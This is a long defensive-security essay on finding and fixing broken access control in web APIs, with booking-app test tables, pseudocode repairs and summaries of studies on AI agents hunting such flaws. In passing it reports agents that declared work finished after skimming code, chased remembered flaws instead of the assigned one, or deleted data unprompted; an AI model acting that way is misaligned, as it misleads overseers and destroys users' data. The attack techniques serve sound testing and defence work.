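Some people now use agents to find such weaknesses on purpose. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks with autonomous AI tools had increased noticeably since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, attackers were using tools meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weak points. Two such tools, Artex and Cairn, are free to download. These tools typically search for systems reachable from the internet and try lists of weak passwords, and they may also abuse API endpoints that developers use to get data.

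The NCSC stressed that the attackers were not exploiting anything new but were working faster, so weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years could now come to light within minutes. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some of the organisations they attacked suffered outages or intrusions.

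The agency's head, Richard Horne, had made much the same argument about cost earlier that month. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, he says that for decades "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", and that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a once unimaginable scale.

This is good evidence that deliberate attackers have found agents useful, but weaker evidence about edge paths. The NCSC mentions API abuse alongside weak passwords, and neither news report gives the number of incidents that involved a missing ownership or role check. An attacker who guesses a password is logged in as a legitimate user, so authorization checks won't keep them out of that user's data.

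### Is it only an old bug?

One objection to this argument is that the weaknesses predate AI. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* quotes the NCSC's review: "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them." The gym's missing check would have been just as familiar to a security tester in 2011, and the remedy is still a few lines of code on the server. Attention to agents may therefore distract developers from work they should have done anyway.

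The objection is right about where the repair belongs, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry. A fault can reasonably wait behind other work if it leads to one attempt in ten years, but not if it leads to ten a year.

Agents can also lead users to break rules without knowing it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many computers of their time had no real protection, only features that prevented mistakes. They said these features might make any breach likely to be deliberate, but refused to call that security. A hidden "Cancel" button is such a feature. It keeps honest members from cancelling each other's bookings by accident, and the few people who go around it know what they are doing, so a service can threaten them with consequences. ICLR, for example, threatened to reject the papers of anyone who used the leaked names and ban them for several years. Such a threat can't deter a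 user who, like Bird, doesn't know that the agent is about to break a rule.

Some of the behaviour that agents expose was never a bug in the ordinary sense. Railway's immediate deletions were tolerable while the callers were mostly developers and their scripts, because a person had already decided what to delete. They became much more dangerous once an agent could guess what to delete.

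## Finding the gaps in one's own application

Unlike an agent that stumbles on an undocumented path, the people who run an application can read its code and decide its rules. They can find gaps by listing every endpoint, writing down the rule for each, and trying to break those rules on a copy of the application. Most of this work is clerical, and research on automating it suggests that covering every endpoint matters more than testing any one of them cleverly.

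### Listing the endpoints

The list should draw on the code, the schema and the logs, because each of them leaves something out.

The code is the fullest source, but developers declare routes in many ways, such as a line in a routing file, a note above a function, or a helper the team wrote. A search for one pattern misses the others. One declaration can also serve several HTTP methods, and each needs its own line in the list because a back end may check one method and not another. For a GraphQL API like the gym's, the list needs a line for every operation rather than every address.

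A schema covers only what somebody chose to document. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2026) point out in *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* that OpenAPI, a common schema format, also cannot express who may use an endpoint. Logs record what callers send, including requests to old versions that the team has forgotten, but they don't show endpoints that nobody has called. Almost nobody had called the exposed endpoint at the Eclipse Foundation.

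Where the lists differ, an endpoint that appears in the logs but not in the current code probably belongs to an older version that is still running. One that appears only in the code may be something the team can delete, which takes less work than testing it. The list should also include any other way to trigger the same action, such as a bulk import, a command-line tool or a support chatbot, since Instagram's password-reset problem arose through an alternative route like these.

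### Writing the rule for each one

The rules seldom exist in one place. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that the intended policy is usually undocumented or scattered through the business logic. Somebody who knows the business therefore has to write it down, and for each endpoint the entry should answer five questions: who may use it, on which items, in what state, how many times or how much, and whether anyone can undo the result. For part of the climbing centres' booking application, the answers might be:

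| Operation | Who | Which items | In what state | How many | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a booking | Members; staff | Their own; any at their branch | Any | No limit | No |
| Make a booking | Members | Any class with a free place | Class starts within 14 days | One per class | Yes, by cancelling |
| Confirm a booking | Members | Their own | Paid | Once per payment | Yes, by cancelling |
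| Cancel a booking | Members | Their own | At least two hours before class | One per request | Only until someone takes the place |
| Cancel a class | Staff | Classes at their branch | Not yet started | One per request | Only by rebooking everyone |

Filling in such a table often shows that nobody has decided some of the rules, such as whether a manager at one branch may cancel a class at another. If two people disagree about this, the back end can't match both answers, and a test would have no agreed result to check against.

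Many of the answers are in the interface, in its hidden buttons, greyed-out dates and field limits. Comparing similar endpoints provides others. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, automated that comparison in a tool called FLINT. It records which check protects each type of item, and flags an endpoint when at least two others that handle the same type have a stricter check. In a plug-in for the messaging program Mattermost, a caller had to own a comment to delete or edit it, but not to undelete it. FLINT found this flaw by comparison, but few of its other discoveries depended on comparison, and the method doesn't help where every endpoint lacks the check.

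### Repeating one person's request as another

The tests need a copy of the application that can't send real emails or charge real cards. They also need test accounts for at least two ordinary users with the same rights and one user in each other role, plus a caller who isn't logged in.

To test ownership rules, the tester logs in as one user, creates an item, and records a request that works on it, then sends the same request with another user's token. Sahin and colleagues added tests of this kind to EvoMaster, an open-source program that tests APIs automatically. In one example, user A creates an item and reads it back, then user B tries to read it and is refused with a 403. The program needs only a schema and logins for at least two users. It found security faults in several of the 52 APIs they tested.

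EvoMaster infers users' permissions from the refusals it receives, so it can probably infer little about an endpoint that refuses no one. A written rule avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on refusals.

Testing with an expired login can make a faulty back end look sound, because the back end refuses every request and the tester counts each refusal as a pass. Before EvoMaster reports that an endpoint has wrongly returned 401 to a logged-in user, it checks that the same login worked on another endpoint that requires authentication. A person can make the same check by having the second user cancel one of their own bookings.

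The other mistake is to test on an item that no longer exists. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a passkey (a login credential kept on a device) as the passkey's owner and then tried to delete it as another user. The passkey was already gone, so the later attempt could not show whether the back end would have allowed the deletion. Restoring the copy before each test prevents this.

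To test rules about order, the tester skips a step, repeats it, or sends the steps in reverse. To test limits, the tester tries the last permitted value and the first forbidden one, and sends several requests at the same moment. Some rules, such as an airline's ban on changing basic economy bookings, can be broken only through a sequence of permitted steps, so the tester should also look for pairs of operations that together achieve something forbidden.

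After each test, the tester compares the stored data with a snapshot taken before the test, reads the reply, and checks for side effects such as emails. None of these checks is enough alone. Yang, Xu and colleagues built monitors for 132 published flaws. The main evidence of a breach was a change in the stored data for 59 flaws, the content of a reply for another 59, and an outside event or other side effect for 14. Replies account for a larger share of FLINT's discoveries, since 82 of the 112 new flaws it found let a caller read something.

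### The booking application under test

Suppose Ana and Ben are members at the same branch, and Ana holds booking 501. The tester restores the copy before every test and gets these results:

| Test | Expected | Reply | Stored data afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cancels 501 a day before the class | Accept | 200 | 501 cancelled | Pass |
| Ben cancels 501 | Refuse | 200 | 501 cancelled | Fail |
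| Ben reads 501 | Refuse | 200, with Ana's phone number | No change | Fail |
| Ben cancels a whole class with `DELETE` | Refuse | 403 | No change | Pass |
| Ben sets the class's status to "cancelled" with `PATCH` | Refuse | 200 | Class and its 12 bookings cancelled | Fail |
| Ana confirms an unpaid booking | Refuse | 200 | Still awaiting payment | Pass |
| Ana cancels 501 ninety minutes before the class | Refuse | 403 | 501 cancelled | Fail |
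| Ana books a class 15 days ahead | Refuse | 403 | No change | Pass |
| Ana books a class 10 days ahead, then moves the booking to one 90 days ahead | Refuse the move | 200 | Booking 90 days ahead | Fail |
| Ana and Ben book the last of 12 places at the same moment | Accept one | 200 and 200 | 13 bookings | Fail |

Six of the ten tests fail. A tester who looked only at the reply codes would have misjudged two tests, passing Ana's late cancellation and failing her unpaid confirmation. A tester who compared only the stored data would have missed that Ben could read Ana's phone number.

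The late cancellation fails because the back end frees the place before it checks the time. Real applications have this fault too. In a set of known flaws, FLINT caught 61, 12 of them only because it took into account where the check was. In those 12 cases the code had a check, but it came after the action, was on a different branch of the code, or applied to only one of several options the caller could choose.

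The unpaid confirmation is harmless because the back end ignored the request, but the reply would mislead a person or an agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that took code 200 for success even though the page reported "401 Unauthorized". Even an accurate reply may not show whether the request should have been allowed. In Graylog, a log management program, users could create access tokens for themselves, but a flaw also let them create tokens for an administrator. The back end gave the same successful reply in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart was to compare the caller with the token's owner.

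Ben can use `PATCH`, the HTTP method for changing part of an item, to get past a role rule that the application enforces for `DELETE`. Ana can get past the date limit on new bookings by moving an existing one. In both cases, a tester who tried only the obvious operation would have reported that the rule worked. The class became overfull because of timing: the back end checked for a free place twice before it filled one. Testing for this requires many runs, since a single run may happen to give the right result.

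Refusals can also leak information. If Ben gets a 403 for bookings that exist and a 404 for those that don't, he can find out which booking numbers are in use without reading any booking. Sahin and colleagues treat this as a fault and recommend that an endpoint consistently return one of the two codes to unauthorised callers.

After the developers fix the six faults, the tester should rerun all ten tests, including Ana's ordinary cancellation, because a back end that refused every request would pass nearly all the others.

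### Why a scanner cannot supply the rule

A code scanner works from rules written before the application existed. Such rules are enough to find injection flaws, but no general rule can settle whether Ben may read Ana's booking. An earlier API testing tool assumed that one user's items are closed to all other users. Sahin and colleagues consider that too strict, since administrators and some other users may have legitimate access.

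Confirming that a check is present doesn't work either. The 112 new flaws FLINT found include 41 where the code checked the wrong item and 40 where it checked nothing. One of these flaws was in a business-intelligence program whose users can delete their own access tokens. Before deleting a token, the code checked whether the caller was allowed to delete tokens belonging to a given owner, but it took the owner's name from the caller's login instead of from the stored token. The check looks right on a quick read, but it always passed, so any user who learned the identifier of someone else's token could delete it.

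In a test by Duarte and colleagues, the scanner Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on applications with 30 known access-control flaws. Only 66 were in the right place, and none described the flaw. Another scanner, CodeQL, also found none of the 30. Yang, Kang and colleagues got similar results on other flaws, and they partly explain why CodeQL found nothing. Its ready-made query for ownership flaws covers only the language C#, which their applications didn't use. Semgrep's rules flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings were almost useless for telling whether the flaw was there.

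### NoTamper and the rules in the page

An early tool got its rules from the page. Bisht, Hinrichs and colleagues (2010), in *NoTamper*, looked for checks that a web form makes in the browser and the server fails to repeat. For an input I, write p_client(I) if the form would let the user send it and p_server(I) if the server would accept it. NoTamper searches for inputs where

p_server(I) is true and p_client(I) is false,

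which is the part of A outside U for a single form.

NoTamper first extracts the form's restrictions from the page's code. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then generates "benign" inputs that meet the restrictions and "hostile" ones that break them. NoTamper sends both kinds to the server and compares the responses. The more closely the response to a hostile input resembles the responses to benign ones, the more likely the server accepted the hostile input, and the higher NoTamper ranks that input for a person to examine.

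*Automated detection of parameter tampering opportunities and vulnerabilities in web applications* (Bisht, Hinrichs and colleagues, 2014) gives a longer account. A bank's transfer form offered customers a menu of their own accounts. NoTamper sent an account number of 0 and got back almost the same page as for a valid transfer. The researchers followed this up by hand and moved $1 between the accounts of two unrelated people. The bank, which had more than 30,000 customers, fixed the fault within a day. At an online computer shop, entering a negative quantity of one product reduced the price of the whole order.

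The bank's flaw was unusually easy to notice. In the common ownership failure, the server checks that an account exists but not who owns it. NoTamper would have missed that flaw at the bank unless a tester had supplied another customer's account number.

Bisht and colleagues also built a tool that reads the server's code, and compared it with NoTamper on six open-source applications. NoTamper confirmed 21 exploits and the code-reading tool 45. Measured against the code-reading tool, NoTamper raised 23 false alarms and missed 24 exploits. One false alarm came from a site that accepted an impossible birth date but stored it as 0000-00-00, which checking the stored data would have revealed. One missed exploit used a cookie left over from installation, which made anyone who registered with it set an administrator. The cookie did not appear in any form, so NoTamper could not find it from the page.

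### ABSENTIA and the value of a list

ABSENTIA, the system that Duarte and colleagues published in October 2026, has language-model agents read the source code and infer the rules. It first maps the application. One agent works out which framework, database and login library the application uses, and whether it separates users by ownership, by role or by both. Two more agents independently report how the code declares routes, reads values from requests, queries the database and checks permissions. An ordinary program then searches for these patterns and records the code behind each route.

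A separate agent then examines each route. It first lists what the route should guarantee, for example that only the account that owns an invoice can read it. Next, it finds the code that is supposed to enforce each guarantee. Then it tries to describe a request that would violate the guarantee but that the endpoint would accept. If it succeeds, it reports the request and the relevant lines of code. The agent never runs the application, so somebody still has to confirm each report.

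Duarte and colleagues tested the system on BAC-Bench, their collection of 30 published flaws, each with the code from before and after the repair. They used another model to check a sample of the reports against the code and estimate what share were supported.

| Method | Known flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per flaw tested | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | Not given | Not measured |
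| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | Not measured |
| Undirected agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the improvement, from 3 flaws found to 18, came from giving an agent one route at a time. The undirected agent used the same model and had 200 turns, but it used only 59 on average and declared itself finished in 24 of 30 runs. It had the highest share of confirmed reports even though it missed 27 of the 30 flaws, so a manager who compared the tools only on that share would have chosen it.

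The 51% precision figure may be too high. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's reports. A team can therefore expect to read two or more reports for every real defect. At 15 minutes each, 77 reports take about 19 hours to read, which will usually cost much more than the median $44 for the run.

ABSENTIA found 19 flaws, but it still reported two of them after the developers had fixed them, so only 17 detections were clearly sound. Of the 11 flaws it missed, 8 were on routes that an agent read and misjudged, and 3 were on routes missing from the map. Switching to the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 raised the number of flaws found on mapped routes from 19 to 22 of 27, but recovered none of the 3 on unmapped routes.

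Running the system again can help a little. In five runs on each of eight smaller cases, it found four flaws every time, two only in some runs, and two never. All the flaws in BAC-Bench concern authorization, and none requires combining two routes. The results therefore don't show how well ABSENTIA would find Ana's trick of moving a booking, or a flaw that lets a class become overfull.

### Agents that know where to look

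Ordinary coding agents do much better when somebody tells them which endpoint to examine. Yang, Kang and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on vulnerable and repaired versions of 69 endpoints. Averaged over 35 projects, Claude Code flagged 91.9% of the vulnerable versions and wrongly flagged 12.3% of the repaired ones, while Codex CLI flagged 97.1% and wrongly flagged 22.9%. FLINT did worse on both measures, flagging 85.2% of the vulnerable versions and 27.2% of the repaired ones, although it is a far more elaborate system. In FLINT, a model may propose that a check protects an item, but a conventional program has to verify it.

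FLINT was better at giving the right reason, which matters to whoever has to repair the code. On 41 flaws that FLINT's developers had found themselves, it identified the dangerous line in 28 cases, compared with 21 and 23 for the coding agents. But Yang, Kang and colleagues improved FLINT while running it on these same collections, so its scores probably overstate its ability. The 112 new flaws it discovered are stronger evidence. They came from 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack from accounts with the lowest rights.

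These results fit well with those of Duarte and colleagues. The undirected agent's main problem was that it didn't examine most of the code. A team with a modest budget could sensibly list the endpoints first, then ask a coding agent about each one separately, with the written rule in the instructions. None of these studies tested agents that had the owner's rules, so it is unknown how much the rules would help.

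*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach outside web applications. The system infers unwritten rules in C and C++ programs and compares similar operations. It found 20 of 35 known logic flaws.

Other agents attack a running application. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes one called MAPTA, which solved 83% of 29 access-control challenges at trivial cost. In those challenges, a successful attack reveals a hidden piece of text, so the agent can be certain that it has succeeded. A booking service provides no such confirmation. David and Gervais warn that a transaction that seems to bypass a control may be intended behaviour, and that automated testing alone may not be able to tell the difference.

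### AnonVul and what a low score means

AnonVul, a benchmark that Yang, Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, sets a harder task. Its 132 business-logic flaws come from real software, and an agent has to find each one in a running application without being told the endpoint or the rule. In half of the attempts, the agent can also read the source code. Hidden monitors detect whether the forbidden effect occurred. Each attempt is limited to 20 minutes and $5.

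The best of the six systems in the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts overall, with 19.70% succeeding without the source code and 26.52% with it. Together, the six systems found 63 of the 132 flaws.

Yang, Xu and colleagues had removed the software's name and other identifying details, because a model may remember a published flaw. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, it rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. But one agent that recognised Gitea, a program for hosting code, spent its whole attempt on old flaws it remembered and never tested the target flaw. No model has been trained on reports of the flaws in a company's private application, so the success rate without names is a better guide to how agents would perform on one.

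A score of 23.11% can understate the risk to a flawed application, because the benchmark counts only the one flaw it has selected and an attacker can try more than once. GPT-5.4, for example, reported four other real defects in Gitea and still failed the task.

The score is also not an upper limit for the strongest models. Yang, Xu and colleagues retested ten flaws that all six systems had missed, allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt and adding two newer models. The provider's safeguards blocked GPT-6 Astra on all 20 tasks, so it has no score. An owner testing with a frontier model may run into the same safeguards. Among the other models, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20 attempts. Five of the eight successes across all systems fell within the original limits of time and money, so the larger budget explains only part of the improvement.

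Owners can learn from the agent's failed attempts. In 34.59% of them, the largest group, the agent never worked out which users should be barred from which actions. An owner can give it that information. In another 24.24%, the agent lost control of the process. On the online store software Spree, for example, an agent kept trying made-up order numbers and receiving 404s because it hadn't first created an order. Test accounts that already hold records, such as bookings, would help an agent avoid this problem.

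### What a reviewer should ask to see

A customer, auditor or manager judging such a test should first ask for the list of endpoints and its source. If the list matches the published schema exactly, the testers probably never looked at the code or the logs. If an agent did the work, the reviewer should also ask for a record of which routes it read, because the agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence without one.

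The table of rules comes next, with the name of someone who approved it. If the testers inferred every rule from the code, they may have recorded a mistake as the intended behaviour. A table with ownership and role rules but nothing about order, timing or quantity suggests that the testers worked only from OWASP's list of API risks.

For each test, the reviewer should see the request, the account that sent it, the reply, and the stored data before and after. Some patterns suggest a flaw in the testing. A long run of 401s may mean the login had expired. A long run of 404s may mean the testers guessed item numbers instead of using real ones from a second account. If no test shows the rightful owner succeeding, the refusals may have nothing to do with ownership. If every test is a single request, nobody has looked for rules that can be broken through a series of requests.

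When a report shows no failures, the team still needs to plant a flaw to check that the tests can catch one. Yang, Kang and colleagues did this by weakening repaired code so that the original attack worked again, for instance by making it log a failed check and then continue. The two coding agents caught 27 and 30 of the 31 such cases, while the same model caught 14 when it was shown only a selected part of the code and asked for flaws. A team can do the same on its copy of the application by removing the ownership check from one endpoint and running the tests again. If Ben can now cancel Ana's booking and the report still shows no failures, the earlier clean result didn't show that the ownership checks worked.

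## Enforcing every rule on the server

Once tests show which rules a back end fails to enforce, each fix usually takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to make sure that every route to the same data runs those lines.

### Putting the caller in the query

Tests of the climbing centres' application found that Ben could cancel Ana's booking and that Ana could cancel it too late. Both faults are in the code that handles cancellations:

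```
cancel(caller, booking_id):
    booking = find booking where id = booking_id
    set booking.status to "cancelled"
    if now > booking.class.start - 2 hours: refuse
    reply 200
```

The code never compares the booking's owner with the caller, and it checks the time only after making the change. A repaired version does both first:

```
cancel(caller, booking_id):
    begin transaction
        booking = find and lock booking
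                  where id = booking_id and member = caller.id
        if there is none: reply 404 and stop
        check_may_leave(booking)
        set booking.status to "cancelled"
    commit
    reply 200

check_may_leave(booking):
    if "cancelled" may not follow booking.status: refuse
    if now > booking.class.start - 2 hours: refuse
```

A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. In the repaired code, "refuse" ends the request and abandons the transaction, so the database stays as it was. The server must take `caller.id` from the verified token and `now` from its own clock, because a caller can put anything in the request itself. Ben gets the same 404 whether or not the booking exists.

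A developer could instead load the booking first and compare the owner on a separate line. Yang, Kang and colleagues give a useful test for such checks. Their tool counts a check as enforced if failing it ends the request, if the change happens only in the branch that runs when the check passes, or if the check filters the query that fetches the data. Code that logs a mismatch and then continues fails this test.

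OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* also recommends leaving identifiers out of requests where possible. When the back end receives a request for "my bookings", it can identify the member from the token alone, so the request needs no member number that someone could change.

### Refusing by default

Ben could cancel a class with `PATCH` because the developers had written the role rule only for `DELETE`. The remedy is to keep a list of permitted operations and refuse everything else. For classes, the list might read:

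```
GET     /api/classes         members and staff
DELETE  /api/classes/{id}    staff of that class's branch
```

`PATCH` is missing from the list, so the back end rejects it for everyone. If managers need it to change a class's room, one of them will soon report the problem, and a developer can add an entry. That entry should allow changes to the room but not to the status, because staff could otherwise cancel a class by changing its status, without the refunds that the proper operation sends.

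OWASP advises developers to set this default explicitly, even when their framework (the ready-made code they build an application on) already refuses by default, because a framework's behaviour can change between versions. It also prefers rules based on attributes and relationships to rules based on roles alone. The second entry in the list needs such a rule, because with roles alone the chain would have to create a separate staff role for each branch.

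### Storing the state

To enforce the order of steps, the back end stores each booking's status and accepts only the changes on a list:

| Current status | What happens | New status |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting payment | The payment service reports the full price paid | Paid |
| Paid | The member confirms | Confirmed |
| Awaiting payment, paid or confirmed | The member cancels in time | Cancelled |

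Ana can't confirm an unpaid booking, because no row leads from "awaiting payment" to "confirmed". She also can't revive a cancelled booking and take a place that now belongs to somebody else. The back end can check and change the status in one database command, "set the status to confirmed where the number is 501 and the status is paid", and then see whether the command changed anything.

The first row needs the most care, as Wang and colleagues' study of online shops shows. The back end should get the payment report from the payment service's server, compare the amount with its own stored price, and check that no earlier booking has used the same payment. Cornucopia's *Business Logic Security*, which reproduces part of OWASP's verification standard, also requires all the steps to belong to the same user. Otherwise one member's payment might confirm another's booking.

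A list of permitted changes doesn't stop someone from reaching a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. For example, a passenger whose fare doesn't allow flight changes might upgrade the ticket, change the flight and downgrade again. To prevent this, the airline has to record the original fare and check it before allowing a change.

### Checking limits inside one transaction

The application had two faults involving limits. Ana could move a booking to a class 90 days ahead, and two simultaneous requests could overfill a class. The original code was:

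```
book(caller, class_id, price):
    class = find class where id = class_id
    if class.start > now + 14 days: refuse
    if active bookings in class >= class.places: refuse
    create booking for caller in class at price

move(caller, booking_id, new_class_id):
    booking = find booking
              where id = booking_id and member = caller.id
    set booking.class to new_class_id
```

The repaired version puts the limits in one function that both operations use:

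```
check_may_join(caller, class_id):
    class = find and lock class where id = class_id
    if there is none: refuse
    if class.start < now or class.start > now + 14 days: refuse
    if caller has an active booking in class: refuse
    if active bookings in class >= class.places: refuse
    return class

book(caller, class_id):
    begin transaction
        class = check_may_join(caller, class_id)
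        create booking for caller in class at class.price
    commit

move(caller, booking_id, new_class_id):
    begin transaction
        booking = find and lock booking
                  where id = booking_id and member = caller.id
        if there is none: refuse
        check_may_leave(booking)
        class = check_may_join(caller, new_class_id)
        set booking.class to class
    commit
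```

The price no longer comes from the request, so the back end ignores any lower price that a caller sends. If classes differ in price, `move` also has to charge the difference.

Moving a booking means leaving one class and joining another, so `move` runs both checks. If it ran only the check for joining, Ana could get around the two-hour deadline by moving her booking from a class that starts in an hour to a later one and then cancelling it. None of the earlier tests covered this case.

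The lock makes a second request wait until the first has finished. Suppose a class has 12 places and 11 bookings. Ana's request locks the class, counts 11 and creates the twelfth booking. Ben's request then gets the lock, counts 12 and fails. Without the lock, both requests could count 11 and succeed, even inside transactions, because many databases by default don't let one transaction read another's uncommitted booking.

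The ticketing program pretix works the same way. According to pretix's *Resource locking*, it locks the ticket quota, checks it and creates the ticket in one transaction. Developers should take the lock as late as possible, but always before the check. If pretix can't get the lock within three seconds, it reports an error. Cancelling an order needs no lock on the quota, since it only frees capacity. The climbing centres' `cancel` still locks the booking, to stop two simultaneous cancellations from paying two refunds.

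### Where to put the checks

Developers can put a check in four main places:

| Place | Good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each handler, the code behind one endpoint | Rules that depend on the item, such as the two-hour deadline | Every handler whose developer forgot it |
| Shared middleware, code that requests pass through before reaching a handler | Login, roles and refusal by default | Often the item's owner, because it hasn't loaded the item; jobs that don't arrive as web requests |
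| A policy engine, a separate program that decides whether to allow an action | Rules that several services share | Any fact that nobody supplies; any code that doesn't consult it |
| Row-level security, access rules inside the database | Ownership, whichever code runs the query | Exempt database accounts; most rules about order and quantity |

OWASP prefers application-wide checks to separate checks in each handler, because a single missing check is enough for an attacker and was reportedly enough for the gym's agent.

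*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) points out that policy engines such as Open Policy Agent, Cedar and Google's Zanzibar decide reliably when they have all the relevant facts, but that the application usually has to provide those facts. An engine can refuse Ben's request to cancel booking 501 only if it has data showing that Ana owns the booking.

Row-level security avoids that problem because the database already holds the facts. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes one implementation. The owner of a table switches the feature on and writes a condition, such as that a booking's member must match the current user. PostgreSQL then applies the condition to every row in a normal query, so if a developer forgets the ownership check in a new endpoint, the endpoint still returns only the caller's own bookings. If the feature is on but nobody has written a condition, the query returns no rows.

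This protection has gaps that are easy to miss. Superusers always bypass it, and so does the table's owner unless the owner chooses otherwise. Many web applications connect to the database through one account for all members. If that account owns the tables, the conditions may have no effect. Even if it doesn't, the back end still has to pass the database the identity of the member making each request. PostgreSQL also exempts `TRUNCATE`, the command that empties a whole table. By default, a row has to satisfy only one of several conditions, so adding another can widen access but not narrow it.

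Updating a row that a condition hides usually produces no error. The database returns a count of zero changed rows, and if the back end ignores that count, Ben will see a message that Ana's booking has been cancelled. Conditions that read a second table can also use outdated information. In PostgreSQL's example, an administrator lowers a user's access level and then edits a document, but a query that the user runs at the same moment can still return the new text.

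A small team could reasonably use middleware to check logins and refuse requests by default, shared functions to enforce deadlines and limits, and row-level security as a second check on ownership. Cornucopia's *Broken Access Controls*, a copy of OWASP's guidance, recommends building access control once and reusing it. It also recommends enforcing a business's own limits in domain models, the code that represents things like bookings and classes.

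### Every route to the same action

Fixing a fault on one route can leave it open on another. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, alleges this happened at the telecommunications company Optus before its 2022 data breach. According to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, ACMA says a code change weakened an access check on an API. About three years later, in August 2021, Optus noticed the error on its main website and fixed it there. The same error remained at a second address, which was unused but reachable from the internet. An attacker then obtained the personal information of more than 9.5 million current and former customers, according to the court statement Cyber Daily quotes. If ACMA is right, a check shared by both addresses would probably have needed only one repair.

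Checks in front of an application have a similar weakness. Barracuda (2023) retells an OWASP example in which a social network limits password guesses with a component separate from the API's code. A test version of the API runs on another server without that component, so attackers can guess there as often as they like.

Support tools, bulk imports and command-line programs should therefore call the same `cancel` function as the website and never write to the database directly. If staff are allowed to cancel after the deadline, the function can contain that exception and record which employee used it. A chatbot that acts for a member should have only that member's permissions.

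Undo periods also belong in the shared function, not only in a dashboard, where Railway originally had its 48-hour delay. With a soft delete in the back end, the delete function marks each record with the deletion time and the owner's deadline for reversing it. Ordinary queries leave out marked records, and a scheduled job erases them when the period ends. No caller can shorten the period. If the service must sometimes erase data immediately, for instance to comply with a privacy request, that should be a separate operation open to very few people. Backups need at least the same delay before they are erased.

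Restoring the record may not be enough. If the climbing centres immediately give a cancelled place to the next person on the waiting list, Ana can get her booking back only by taking that person's place. The application could hold each cancelled place for ten minutes before offering it to someone else. That delay matters little a week before the class but might be too long on the day. Soft deletion also gives developers another check to forget, because any query that doesn't exclude deleted records will show them. Developers can reduce that risk by making ordinary queries go through a shared view that leaves out deleted records.

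### BACGuard, a check from outside the application

Some owners can't repair their application because they bought it from someone else. Ndebugre's BACGuard is a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request before the application does. If Ben tried to cancel Ana's booking, BACGuard would handle the request in four steps:

1. It verifies the token and finds that the caller is Ben, who is not an administrator.
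2. It matches the address to a type of item and finds that the request concerns booking 501.
3. It looks up the owner in the application's database by following a foreign key, a column that links one table to another, from the booking to Ana.
4. It replies 403, and the request never reaches the application.

Ben can't change the outcome by claiming in the request that the booking is his, because BACGuard looks up the owner in the database. BACGuard finds these links automatically. It uses a language model only when fixed rules can't decide a case, mainly to check whether a reply contains another user's data.

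Ndebugre compared several defences on VAmPI, an application with deliberate flaws:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Web application firewall | 40% | 25% |
| A language model judging every request | 83% | 7.9% |
| BACGuard | 100% | 0% |

A web application firewall looks for suspicious patterns in a request's text, and a request to cancel somebody else's booking contains none. The 150 attacks behind the 100% figure were only five distinct attacks, each repeated 30 times. BACGuard also blocked every attack on five other applications, but those tests had only one to three attacks each. Ndebugre then tried it on crAPI, an application that had not been used to develop it. BACGuard refused five requests for other people's vehicle locations and allowed the one from the vehicle's owner.

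In a larger test with 1,732 legitimate requests to three applications, BACGuard blocked none. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.22%, so a service with 100,000 legitimate requests a day could still wrongly refuse up to 220 of them. Scripts generated this traffic, and real users may do legitimate things that the scripts didn't. In a separate test, BACGuard wrongly blocked 3 of 600 requests with Claude Opus as its language model, and none with two cheaper models.

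BACGuard depends on ownership data that it can read and interpret. Without access to the database, it can still verify tokens and apply documented roles, but it can't check ownership unless the application offers another way to look it up. Users may also have legitimate reasons to use items they don't own. In artificial databases with shared items, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests, while a version that also read the sharing tables blocked none. When the tables don't determine who may do what, this version leaves the decision to the application or to further review.

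A check outside the application also has to interpret each request exactly as the application does. Ndebugre found two ways past an early version of BACGuard, one using doubled slashes in the address and the other a repeated parameter. After he fixed both, 180 disguised versions of the attacks failed. When BACGuard runs without a language model, it lets requests to unknown routes through by default, although operators can set it to refuse them. These are the routes developers are most likely to have forgotten.

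Most of BACGuard's decisions took about a millisecond, but those that needed the language model took about two seconds. When a tenth of requests went to the model, throughput fell from 232 to 42 requests per second. Open Policy Agent made the same decisions about requests as BACGuard when Ndebugre gave it the same facts, so BACGuard's main contribution is collecting those facts.

The flaws in these tests all concern who may see or change something. BACGuard would not stop Ana from moving her own booking 90 days ahead, and it would have let PocketOS's agent delete a volume the account owned. BACGuard is most useful as a temporary measure while someone repairs the code, or for software that nobody will repair.

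### Cost, working scripts and unwritten rules

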